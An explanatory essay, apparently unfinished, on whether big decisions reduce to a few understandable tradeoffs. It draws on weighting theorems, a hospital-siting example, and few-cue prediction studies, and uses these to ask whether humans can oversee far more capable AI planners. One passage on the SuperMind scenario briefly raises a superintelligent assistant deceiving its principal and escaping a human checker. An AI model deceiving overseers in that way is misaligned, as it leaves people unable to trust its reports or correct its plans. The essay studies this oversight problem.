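# Whether consequential decisions reduce to a few understandable tradeoffs

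## The claim and what it would mean for instructing AI

Decision analysis studies how people choose, and how they might choose better, when their goals conflict. Public bodies use its methods to choose a road's route or rank projects for cleaner water. These problems often look hopelessly complicated at first, and the analysts' job is to find the comparisons that somebody actually has to make. This practice reflects a broader claim that a consequential decision, however complicated, usually reduces to a few tradeoffs that the person deciding can understand. A tradeoff is a choice in which gaining in one respect means losing in another.

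The claim bears on whether humans can direct AI systems far more capable than themselves, as many people who think about advanced AI hope. In one common picture, the AI system devises plans and a human chooses among them. The human is the *principal*, the person or body that a plan serves and that must approve it. The *planner* is whoever or whatever devises the plans, which may be a staff, an analyst or an AI system. If the claim is true, the principal can stay in charge without following the planner's reasoning. If it is false, or true only of the plans that people make for one another, the principal's approval could become a formality.

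### Three sites for a hospital

Suppose a health authority has a fixed budget for one new hospital and three possible sites. Each site is an *option*. The sites differ in three ways that matter to the authority, called *attributes*: average ambulance arrival time, the number of beds the site can hold, and the number of years until the hospital opens.

| Site | Ambulance journey | Beds | Years until opening |
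|---|---|---|---|
| Station Road | 10 minutes (score 100) | 450 (score 0) | 7 (score 25) |
| Airfield | 20 minutes (score 0) | 600 (score 100) | 4 (score 100) |
| Old Mill | 18 minutes (score 20) | 450 (score 0) | 8 (score 0) |

The scores run from 0 for the worst of the three sites to 100 for the best, following the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). Scores in between lie on a straight line, which is a simplification, since the last fifty beds probably help less than the first fifty.

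The authority can reject Old Mill immediately because Station Road matches it on beds and has a shorter journey and an earlier opening. Old Mill is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The authority can reject it without deciding how much beds matter. The two remaining sites make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option dominates. Switching from one of these sites to the other improves at least one attribute but worsens another.

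To choose between the survivors it needs *weights*, numbers that say how much a given change in one attribute counts against changes in the others. Say it gives 0.5 to the journey, 0.3 to beds and 0.2 to the opening date. An *additive value model* multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

- Station Road: (0.5 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 25) = 55
- Airfield: (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 100) + (0.2 × 100) = 50
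- Old Mill: (0.5 × 20) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0) = 10

Station Road scores highest, by a narrow margin. An authority that chose Airfield instead would give up 5 points. The *value lost* is this gap between the best option and the chosen one, judged by all the attributes and the true weights.

A weight applies to a particular range of outcomes, not to how important an attribute sounds. If all three hospitals would open within a month of each other, the opening date would deserve almost no weight, even from an authority desperate for a new hospital. The Government Analysis Function says inexperienced practitioners often give a heading like "safety" a large weight before checking whether the options differ much in safety. It recommends asking people to compare the swing from worst to best on each attribute.

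The example also shows what it means for a decision to reduce. Airfield is better on both beds and opening date, so the authority only has to decide whether taking ten minutes off the average ambulance journey is worth 150 beds and three years. If the weights on beds and opening date stay in a three-to-two ratio, Station Road wins when the journey gets more than about 47 percent of the total weight, and Airfield wins below that. The authority can know which side of that threshold it is on with only a rough idea of its weights.

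How many attributes matter depends on the weights as well as on the sites. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard textbook of the field, proposed a "test of importance" that an attribute passes if leaving it out of the analysis would change the best choice. With the weights above, only the ambulance journey passes. Station Road still wins without beds or without the opening date, once the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the journey's weight is lowered to 0.4, with 0.36 for beds and 0.24 for the opening date, Airfield wins by 60 to 46. Leaving out either beds or the opening date would then make Station Road the winner, even though it scores 14 points lower when all three attributes are counted. Airfield wins only when its two moderate advantages are added together, so a summary that dropped either one would mislead.

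This is awkward for a busy principal, because somebody has to look at all the attributes to find out which can safely be dropped. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, think analysts seldom use Keeney and Raiffa's test because answering it mentally is so demanding and error-prone.

Adding up scores also requires the exchange rate between any two attributes to stay the same whatever happens on a third. If the authority would give up many beds for a faster journey to a hospital that opens soon, but few for a faster journey to one that opens in eight years, a simple sum no longer represents its preferences. According to the Government Analysis Function, the usual warning sign is a person who answers a question about tradeoffs with "it depends".

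### Attributes and drivers

The table leaves out nearly everything an engineer would want to know. Airfield might open three years sooner because the ground is flat, there is nothing to demolish, a main road already reaches the gate, and several hundred other facts about drains, permits and subcontractors are favorable. These are *drivers*, which are inputs or steps that make a plan work, whether or not the principal cares about them for their own sake.

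In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney draws nearly the same line between "means" and "fundamental" objectives. In his example of an oil pipeline, following authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents matter because they save lives, spare the environment and keep down repair costs. Only these last three objectives should be used to compare pipelines. An analyst who also scored safety procedures would be counting the same benefit twice.

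So a plan can work for thousands of reasons and still have few effects that matter to the principal, which means a long explanation of why it works need not make the decision complicated. This is the strongest reason to think the claim might hold even with a very capable planner, since most of what the planner knows that the principal doesn't would be about drivers.

Drivers and attributes are less separate than the pipeline makes them look, though. Some drivers are also attributes. If the Airfield plan is quick because it drains the site onto a neighbour's fields, the drainage is both part of how the plan works and something the authority would want to know about. Every entry in the table is also a forecast that depends on drivers, so if one of the several hundred facts is wrong, "4 years" may be wrong, and nothing in the table will show it.

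A principal can also misjudge a choice when a summary reports a driver in place of the attribute it affects, even if every figure in the summary is accurate. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a 1987 experiment in which people compared ways of controlling pollution. The participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions relative to the level of illness, which was what they ultimately cared about.

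### Instructing a planner that nobody can follow

An AI system that follows instructions leaves the choice of goals to people. Seth Herd, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, expects the developers of the first AI systems with general human-level ability to rely mainly on this approach, partly because it is close to what they already do and partly because it keeps them in control. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly describes the goal as systems that follow our instructions in safe ways. Herd acknowledges an obvious weakness, which is that people give foolish instructions, some of which could accidentally be catastrophic. One partial remedy is for the system to predict the likely results of any major request and check with the principal before acting. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*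 already includes a version of this idea, a preview in which the AI describes what it will do before doing it.

A preview is only useful to someone who can judge it. If an honest preview of a plan lists ten thousand effects, many of them in terms that no human has learned, the principal can do little more than approve or reject the plan. But if the preview can be reduced to a table like the one for the hospital, a principal who could never have foreseen the consequences can still choose among them. For example, the health authority can decide what a shorter ambulance journey is worth without understanding soil mechanics.

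Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, builds this division of labour into a general scheme for using superintelligent systems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise one another's. Humans choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, which point out problems and clarify the tradeoffs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks. Drexler's precedent is the large human institution, which can send a spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands the whole spacecraft. Drexler's earlier "open agency" model has much the same parts.

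*What Success Might Look Like*, a post on the blog Working Through AI, gives the fullest picture of what this would be like for the human. Alice is the chief executive of a company that runs SuperMind, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything. She cannot understand her company's research, so her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, spends the night absorbing the latest results and trying different ways to explain them to her. In the morning Alice looks at a dashboard with figures and a short summary for each department. One team is building an enormous facility under a mountain range. The equipment inside resembles nothing from 2025, but Alice recognises the facility as a data centre because it serves the same function. Bob then takes her through a series of interactive models, changing them as she asks questions. After a few hours they settle on some key decisions for her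 to think about over lunch.

According to the post, this is possible because Alice only needs to know what SuperMind is doing to the variables she already recognises, much as a shopper can tell that a product is broken without knowing how it was made. The general principle is that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Where it isn't, the post says Alice has to work with the AI to reshape the problem into pieces she can handle. This assumes that every such problem can be reshaped that way, which is a lot to assume.

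The scenario assumes that Bob is honest. AI systems from another company check his work, and the post concedes that a human liaison officer who also questions Bob would never catch a superintelligent AI that meant to deceive him. This assumption makes the scenario a useful test of whether Alice's choice really fits into a morning, separate from whether Bob can be trusted. Even a perfectly honest Bob has to decide which effects to show her, so most of the narrowing happens before she sees her decision points.

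### Four versions of the claim

The claim that big decisions come down to a few tradeoffs could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim can be about decisions themselves, meaning that few attributes separate the good available options from the bad. Marttunen and colleagues explain how this could be true even when the official list of concerns is long. An attribute affects the choice only if it is important and the options differ on it. One of their cases, a wastewater plan for a district near Zürich, had 19 attributes and 13 options. Every option scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for contamination of groundwater by biocides, so that attribute could not affect the choice however much anyone cared about it. Phosphate recovery, by contrast, ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Sometimes the options that do better on one attribute also do better on another, as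 with beds and opening date in the hospital example, and then it hardly matters how the principal divides the weight between the two. The critical tradeoffs are between attributes where doing better on one means doing worse on the other.

A different, psychological claim is that people use only a few attributes when they choose, however many there are. In the research that Marttunen and colleagues review, people facing personally important decisions, such as which house to take, put high weights on a few objectives and paid less attention to the rest. This could be a sensible way to save effort or a failing. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people who listed their objectives for a decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. If that is typical, a principal can feel that a choice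 is simple because nearly half of the relevant objectives have not come to mind.

Staffs tend to give a leader a short paper with a few options and a few points for and against each. The paper may be short because little else mattered, but a leader with ten minutes to read would get a short paper anyway, so its length is weak evidence that the decision was simple. Institutions also don't always simplify. Marttunen and colleagues observe that lists of objectives in public decisions tend to grow, because specialists describe their own fields in detail and interested parties add objectives that favour the option they already prefer.

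The version of the claim that matters most for AI covers plans from a planner much stronger than any human. Almost all the available evidence concerns human-scale options, meaning plans that a person could have proposed and whose main effects can be described in terms people already use. A hospital on an old airfield is one example. Alice's underground data centre may be another, which is partly why the scenario is so easy to follow. People disagree about whether a planner like SuperMind would mostly return plans of this kind, and even a very strong result about hospitals and wastewater would not settle the question.

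## Theorems on how much exact weights matter

The oldest evidence about human-scale options is mathematical. Several theorems suggest that a principal can often skip working out exact weights, because weights well away from the best ones give nearly the same result, a property called the *flat maximum*. Skipping this step can save considerable time. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) cites an analysis of energy policy that took eight hours to establish one person's preferences across eleven attributes. But the theorems depend on a condition about how the attributes vary together, and *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) argued that real decisions almost always violate it.

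### The case for equal weights

The problem first came up in mental testing, where someone who sets an exam has to decide how many marks each question is worth. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, that with enough questions this decision makes almost no difference to how the candidates compare.

Newman states the result in terms of *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If an exam has k questions, the correlation between the totals from two different sets of weights falls short of 1, on average, by an amount on the order of 1/k, so doubling the length of the exam roughly halves the gap. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) requires every question to count in the right direction and the questions to correlate positively with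 one another. Candidates who do well on one question then tend to do well on the rest, so mostly the same people get the highest totals whichever questions carry the most marks.

Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, showed a similar flatness in experiments that pay people for accurate answers. A participant whose answers are well short of the best still earns almost the full reward, so the payments do little to encourage care. They remark that researchers had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They studied payments rather than attribute weights, but part of the explanation applies to both. A smooth curve is nearly level around its maximum, so a small error there causes only a very small loss. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

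Wainer works through the simplest case, a prediction from a single *cue*. A cue is a piece of information that helps to predict an outcome, whether or not anyone values it for its own sake. If the best weight on the cue is 0.9, the prediction explains 81 percent of the variation in the outcome. With any weight between 0.8 and 1.0, it still explains at least 80 percent.

For a choice between options, two attributes are enough to show what happens. Rescale both attributes so that they have the same average and the same spread, and let p be the correlation between them across the options. The principal's true score gives weight w to the first attribute and 1 − w to the second. A lazier score gives each attribute a half. The variance of the true score, which measures its spread, is 1 − 2(1 − p)w(1 − w). The variance of the equal-weights score is (1 + p)/2, and the covariance of the two scores,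 which measures how far they vary together, also comes to (1 + p)/2. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation between the two scores:

√((1 + p)/2) ÷ √(1 − 2(1 − p)w(1 − w))

Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated, so p = 0, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The formula then gives a correlation of √0.5/√0.625, or 0.89. So a principal who cares three times as much about one attribute as the other can weight them equally and still get scores close to the true ones. At five to one, the correlation is 0.83. More lopsided weights can't push it below 0.71 unless the attributes correlate negatively.

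*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a lower bound, for any number of attributes, on the correlation between the equal-weights score and the score from any other non-negative weights that add up to 1. The bound comes from a table of the correlations between every pair of attributes, with 1s on the diagonal. If no row of the table has a negative average, the correlation between the two scores is at least the smallest row average.

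The proof starts with the covariance of the two scores, which is a weighted average of the row averages and so can't be less than the smallest one. Neither score can have a standard deviation above 1, because averaging standardized attributes never increases their spread. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it is at least as large as the covariance. For three attributes with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the row averages are 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63, so the equally weighted score must correlate at least 0.63 with the true score.

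The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had already found a tighter limit in 1975 for attributes that all correlate equally. As McClelland reports it, for k attributes that correlate at p, the square of the lowest possible correlation is (1 + (k − 1)p)/k, which equals the row average in Hand's table. With ten attributes that correlate at 0.5, the row average is 0.55 and the lowest possible correlation is its square root, 0.74. The correlation falls that low only when all the true weight is on one attribute. Newman tried a less extreme case, in which ten uncorrelated attributes have true weights in the proportions 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Scores from equal weights still correlated 0.89 with scores from the true weights.

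Wainer concluded that people interested only in prediction rarely need unequal weights. Equal weights also have an advantage over weights fitted to past cases, because they are not affected by chance patterns in a particular sample. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* defends equal and even random weights with data from real predictions.

### Choosing among options that nothing dominates

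McClelland doesn't dispute this mathematics, but objects that it was developed for prediction and that a decision is a different kind of problem. Test scores and grades correlate positively across everyone who applies to a graduate school, but an admissions committee can easily decide on applicants who are strong on both or weak on both. It argues about applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other, and among them the correlation is negative. In other decisions the criteria conflict from the start, as when a commuter's faster ways to work cost more.

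With two attributes, removing the dominated options leaves a set whose rankings on the two attributes are exact opposites. An option that ranks lower on the first attribute must do better on the second, because otherwise the higher-ranked option would dominate it.

The pattern is looser with more attributes. In *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, Stillwell and Edwards (1979) filled a table of eight imaginary cars and four attributes with random numbers. Every pair of attributes correlated positively. Four of the cars were dominated, and removing them changed the correlation between the second and third attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. But the third and fourth attributes became more closely aligned, so removing dominated options does not put every pair of attributes in conflict.

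To see how much negative correlation weakens equal weighting, McClelland modelled the Pareto frontier as a quarter circle, with one attribute along each axis. Options scattered along this curve have a correlation of about −0.93 between the attributes. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 again, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.35 between the equal-weight scores and the true scores. Equal weights therefore capture about 12 percent of the variance in the true scores (0.35 squared), compared with 80 percent when the attributes were uncorrelated.

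That comparison makes equal weights look worse than they are for a principal, who needs one good option and doesn't care whether the also-rans are in the right order. McClelland therefore also calculated how much of the best available value the principal would get. Both attributes run from 0 to 1, and the squares of an option's two scores add up to 1. On a curve like this, the option that any set of weights selects has scores in the same proportion as the weights. The true weights select the option with scores of 0.95 and 0.32, which is worth (0.75 × 0.95) + (0.25 × 0.32) = 0.79. Other weights select other options:

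| Weights used | Scores of the option chosen | Value by the true weights | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 (true) | 0.95 and 0.32 | 0.79 | 100% |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.89 and 0.45 | 0.78 | 99% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 95% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 | just under 90% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (reversed) | 0.32 and 0.95 | 0.47 | 60% |

Equal weights return about 90 percent of the best value despite capturing so little of the variance. Reversed weights lose 40 percent.

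A high correlation can be just as misleading. Among the four surviving cars in Stillwell and Edwards's example, scores from equal weights correlated 0.90 with scores from the buyer's true weights, which were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. But equal weights favoured a car that was excellent on the two minor attributes, and choosing it would have lost the buyer 17 percent of the best car's value.

The principal's loss also depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier bulges outward, some option does nearly as well as possible on both attributes. In McClelland's most favorable case, one option scores 0.92 on both, and equal weights can never lose more than about 8 percent. If the frontier is close to a straight line, every gain on one attribute brings an almost equal loss on the other, and the best option is usually near one end. Equal weights then lead to a compromise that isn't very good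 on either attribute. On the straightest frontier for which McClelland gives figures, equal weights already lose 11 percent when the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and they can lose up to 47 percent.

The more attributes there are, the less strongly they can all conflict with one another. If eight attributes all correlate equally, the correlation can't go below −1/7, or about −0.14, because the variance of their sum would otherwise be negative. But equal weights can still do badly when correlations are this weak. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation on the frontier was close to the lowest possible value for every number of attributes. With eight attributes correlated at −0.11, equal weights can capture as little as 3 percent of the variance, by Einhorn and Hogarth's formula.

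### Getting the order right

The same calculations still support much of the original claim. McClelland found that inaccurate weights usually lose little value if they rank the attributes correctly. On the quarter circle, when the smaller true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 yields at least 95 percent of the best value. On the nearly straight frontier, the order is critical, but a principal who gets it right can put all the weight on the more important attribute and lose less than 10 percent.

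David Seaver had seen the same pattern in a 1973 simulation that Stillwell and Edwards report. There were 1,000 options with five attributes, and 100 of the options were undominated. The true weights were steep, in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Scores from equal weights correlated 0.75 with the true scores across all the options, but only 0.51 among the undominated ones. Much flatter weights in the right order, in the proportions 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, gave correlations of 0.97 across all the options and 0.96 among the undominated ones. With those flatter weights in the wrong order, the correlation among the undominated options was slightly negative.

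The same is true of the hospital decision. If the health authority weighted its three attributes equally, it would choose Airfield and lose 5 of a possible 55 points, measured by its true weights. If it said only that the ambulance journey matters most, then beds, then the opening date, an analyst could turn this order into weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. With these weights, the authority would choose Station Road, which is also the best choice by its true weights.

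Real data give similar results. Newman reanalysed the Automobile Club of Southern California's ratings of 24 cars on eleven attributes. Fuel economy conflicted with acceleration, quietness and crash protection. The club's weights put a Volvo first, while equal weights put a BMW first. McClelland calculated that choosing the BMW would have lost 13 percent of the value. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance also put the Volvo first.

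Stillwell and Edwards found the order of the weights nearly as useful in a much larger problem. In 1977 the Los Angeles school district asked Edwards to help evaluate seven plans for desegregating its schools. The final list of objectives had 144 measures. The two researchers thought this was far too many, but nobody could remove any without offending an interested party. None of the seven plans dominated another. Scores based on the order of the weights, in some versions with the size of the largest weight added, correlated at least 0.98 with scores from the school board's full weights. Scores from equal weights correlated no more than 0.92. Every method put the same plan first, so the difference didn't affect the choice.

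Later work has mostly refined the formulas that turn a ranking of attributes into weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* tested three formulas and found all of them surprisingly good at identifying the best option. Burk and Nehring (2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real decisions. The rank-sum formula, which produced the 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 above, is among the oldest and simplest, and it generally performed almost as well as the best ones. However, in the simulations of *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, weights from judgments about ratios beat weights from rankings in some conditions, even though the judgments contained random errors.

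A principal may need to supply little more than a ranking, which is far more realistic than answering eight hours of questions. But a ranking can be hard to agree on. Stillwell and Edwards describe a study in which ten specialists from eight countries weighed seven attributes of possible nuclear waste sites. Each specialist was fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.93 between a person's first and second sets of weights. The average correlation between two different specialists' weights was only 0.39, and for one pair it was −0.27. So a single person can probably give a stable ranking, but the members of a government or a company may disagree about what the ranking should be.

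The ranking also has to reflect how much the available options differ on each attribute. Opening dates, for example, were unimportant when all the hospitals would open in the same month. A new set of plans can therefore change the order even if the principal's values stay the same. A principal who gives a planner one ranking and never revisits it could end up with the attributes in the wrong order, which is the most harmful mistake.

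### Missing attributes and better planners

These theorems justify using rough weights but not leaving out attributes. They compare two scores that use the same list of attributes, and nearly all assume the list is complete. The Automobile Club considered price separately from its eleven attributes, so no reweighting of the eleven would have shown a buyer that the Volvo cost almost twice as much as a Volkswagen Rabbit.

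In the quarter circle example, putting all the weight on the first attribute lost just 5 percent because the principal knew which attribute mattered more. Ignoring the first attribute instead would have lost 68 percent. The risk also grows with the number of attributes. Suppose ten attributes matter equally and the frontier is the ten-dimensional version of the quarter circle. Ignoring any one of them loses about 5 percent of the best value, so each looks dispensable, but choosing by only three of them loses 45 percent.

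In prediction, omitting a cue does less harm when the cues are positively correlated, because the remaining cues contain much of the same information. By Hand's formulas, if two cues each correlate 0.5 with an outcome and 0.9 with each other, the first explains 25 percent of the variance and adding the second raises this only to about 26 percent. If the cues are uncorrelated, the second adds another 25 percentage points. Among options on the Pareto frontier, attributes tend to be negatively correlated, which makes omissions even more harmful. The options that look best on the attributes in the summary will often do badly on one it omits.

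A capable planner makes this situation more likely. When a mediocre staff gives a principal good, middling and bad plans, the attributes may well correlate positively, because a badly made plan tends to be bad in several ways. The conditions for the flat maximum then hold, at least roughly. A planner good enough to discard every dominated plan leaves only plans that are better in some respects and worse in others, which is McClelland's unfavourable case.

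Discarding the dominated plans does no harm in itself, because an additive value model with positive weights never selects a dominated option. Whatever dominates it has a higher total. In Stillwell and Edwards's example, equal weights would have picked the same car from all eight as from the surviving four, with the same loss of 17 percent. But keeping the bad plans makes the weights look less important than they are. If the principal ranks a menu padded with bad plans using several sets of weights, the rankings will mostly match, and the differences will mostly be near the top, among the plans the principal might choose.

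A stronger planner could also invent new plans and so change the shape of the frontier. If it found a plan that was close to the best on every attribute, the frontier would bulge outward and almost any sensible weights would lead to a good choice. McClelland remarks that there is then hardly a decision left to make. But if the planner had already made every improvement that required no sacrifice, and each further gain on one attribute required an almost equal loss on another, the frontier would be nearly straight. The choice would then depend almost entirely on the principal's ranking. McClelland chose the curves because they are convenient and roughly fit familiar decisions, and the mathematics does not determine which shape a much stronger planner would produce.

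## Prediction contests between few-cue rules and full models

The theorems about weights assume a fixed list of attributes, so they can't show whether a shorter list would be enough. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested short lists directly by comparing how well simple rules and full statistical models predict.

These contests test how many cues a forecast needs, not how many attributes a decision involves. A planner could use thousands of cues to forecast a hospital's opening date and still give the principal a single date. So even a clear win for simple rules would not prove that a decision has few tradeoffs. But it would let a principal who doubted a forecast check it with a few facts and some mental arithmetic, which would be useful when nobody can follow the planner's reasoning.

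### Judges, equal weights and regression

Robyn Dawes's 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, brings together five studies in which people and formulas made the same predictions from the same cues. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on an eleven-part personality test to judge who was psychotic and who was neurotic. In two others, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois psychology students from ten cues, such as test scores and ratings by fellow students. The fourth compared an Oregon admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the faculty's later opinion of them. In the fifth, people estimated the values of ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated from their size, shape and shade of grey.

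The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the true outcomes.

| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
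| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Regression finds the weights that best fit a set of past cases, and the last column shows how well those weights predicted cases outside that set. The random weights always have the correct sign, and each figure in their column is an average over 10,000 sets of weights.

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and they beat regression in three of the four studies that tested both. The exception is the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per cue. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights, and the grade studies had only nine. The faculty ratings study fits the rule less well, because it had 37 students per cue and regression still did worse, although the regression weights came from only half of the students.

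The most quoted comparison, a correlation of 0.19 for the admissions committee against 0.48 for equal weights, is less reliable than it looks. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so the 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), also point out that regression had to predict new cases while equal weights did not. This matters less than the small sample, because equal weights leave nothing to fit once somebody has decided the direction of each cue.

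Equal-weight models still use every cue. Dawes's best example of a rule that uses fewer is from a study of bankruptcy prediction. A researcher gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. A rule using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80 percent correctly, slightly more than fitted linear models did. Only nine of the 43 officers did better than this rule.

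Somebody had to know to look at that ratio. Dawes thought that people are good at choosing cues but bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, noted specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had noted did. So a principal who relies on a short rule also relies on whoever chose the cues.

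### Take-the-best

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule that drops most of the cues as well as the weights. They called it take-the-best. It guesses which of two things has more of some unknown quantity, such as which of two German cities has more people. In the form that most later contests use, it works like this:

1. Rank the cues by *validity*. A cue's validity is the share of correct guesses it gives, among the pairs where it gives any guess at all.
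2. Compare the two cities on the top cue.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. If the cue doesn't separate them, go on to the next one. If no cue separates them, guess.

Suppose the best cue is being the national capital and the next best is having a team in the top soccer league. Neither Hamburg nor Heidelberg is the capital, so the first cue doesn't distinguish them. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's example, Hamburg has a team and Heidelberg doesn't, so the rule picks Hamburg, and it would do so even if ten further cues favoured Heidelberg.

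Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best against regression on 20 datasets. The tasks included guessing which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two stretches of highway had more accidents. They reported the contest in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a book by Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group. According to a blog review of the book, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent on cases the models had already seen. On new cases, regression fell to 68 percent and take-the-best to 71. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and regression 7.7, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton.

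Regression had a handicap in that contest because it received each cue only as a yes or no. When given the full numbers, regression and take-the-best tied at 76 percent. Take-the-best's score rose too, presumably because numbers separate more pairs than yes-or-no cues do. Only two of the datasets had more than 100 objects, and many had between 10 and 30. In a later round, Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by three percentage points. Overall, a rule that used a third of the cues did about as well as regression on small problems, and slightly worse than the best method available.

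Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term *ecological rationality* for the idea that how well a few-cue rule works depends on its environment. The useful question is therefore which environments suit it.

Few-cue rules may not suit choices that involve tradeoffs between attributes. Keeney and Raiffa had dismissed such rules as rarely reasonable, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein replied that the two had never tested them. But Keeney and Raiffa were writing about choices between things people value, where ignoring something usually does more harm than it does in a forecast. If the health authority applied take-the-best to its own attributes, it would choose the site with the shortest ambulance journey, even if that journey were shorter by only one second.

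### Two facts about a defendant

The 1990s contests leave open whether short rules only win when data are scarce. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, had 165,000 cases from a large American city. In each, a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant charged with a nonviolent offence or to set bail, which many defendants can't pay. The researchers compared two ways of predicting who would miss a court date. One was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees (1,000 in this case), and it used 64 facts about the charges and the defendant. The other used only the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates:

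| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

Under the two-fact rule, a 19-year-old who has never missed a court date gets 8 points, and one who has missed one gets 14. If judges released everyone who scored below 10.5, they would release 84 percent of defendants instead of the actual 69 percent, and the share who miss court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. At every threshold, the rule did almost exactly as well as the random forest.

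Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so these results depend partly on a model's estimates. Jung and colleagues checked how much their estimates would change if judges could see an unrecorded trait that doubled the odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date. The estimates usually moved by about half a percentage point.

The judges did worse than the rule largely because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90 percent of defendants and others only half. The judges also released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

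In this example, the forecast needs two cues, age and missed court dates. Whoever sets the threshold then makes one tradeoff, between jailing fewer people and having more people miss court. The decision is this simple partly because the law in that jurisdiction did not let judges consider public safety. If it had, judges would have needed a second forecast, and the same two cues might not have been enough for it.

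The researchers then tried the same approach on 22 public datasets with between 11 and 93 features each. Their method picks a few features, fits weights by regression and rounds them to small whole numbers. They measured success by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a malignant cell, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 50 percent. Rules with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87 percent, about the same as regression with all the features. Random forests averaged 92 percent.

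Jung and colleagues call that gap smaller than one might have thought. It can also look large, since the short rules put 13 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order and the forests misorder 8.

Part of their explanation is that yes-or-no decisions forgive errors. An error in a score changes the decision only if it pushes a case across the threshold, and most cases aren't close to it. They treat the simplification as random noise added to the full model's score. If γ is the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

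AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) ÷ √(1 + γ))

If a full model has an AUC of 92 percent, noise as large as the spread of its scores (γ = 1) lowers the AUC only to 84 percent. A γ of about 0.56 lowers it to 87 percent.

Jung and colleagues included a task among their 22 datasets only if a person could plausibly learn to do it from the listed features, so the datasets were not a random sample of problems. They left out image recognition, where the features are the brightness values of individual pixels, and they say their conclusions apply only to fields where people usually decide without a computer.

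### When the first few cues are enough

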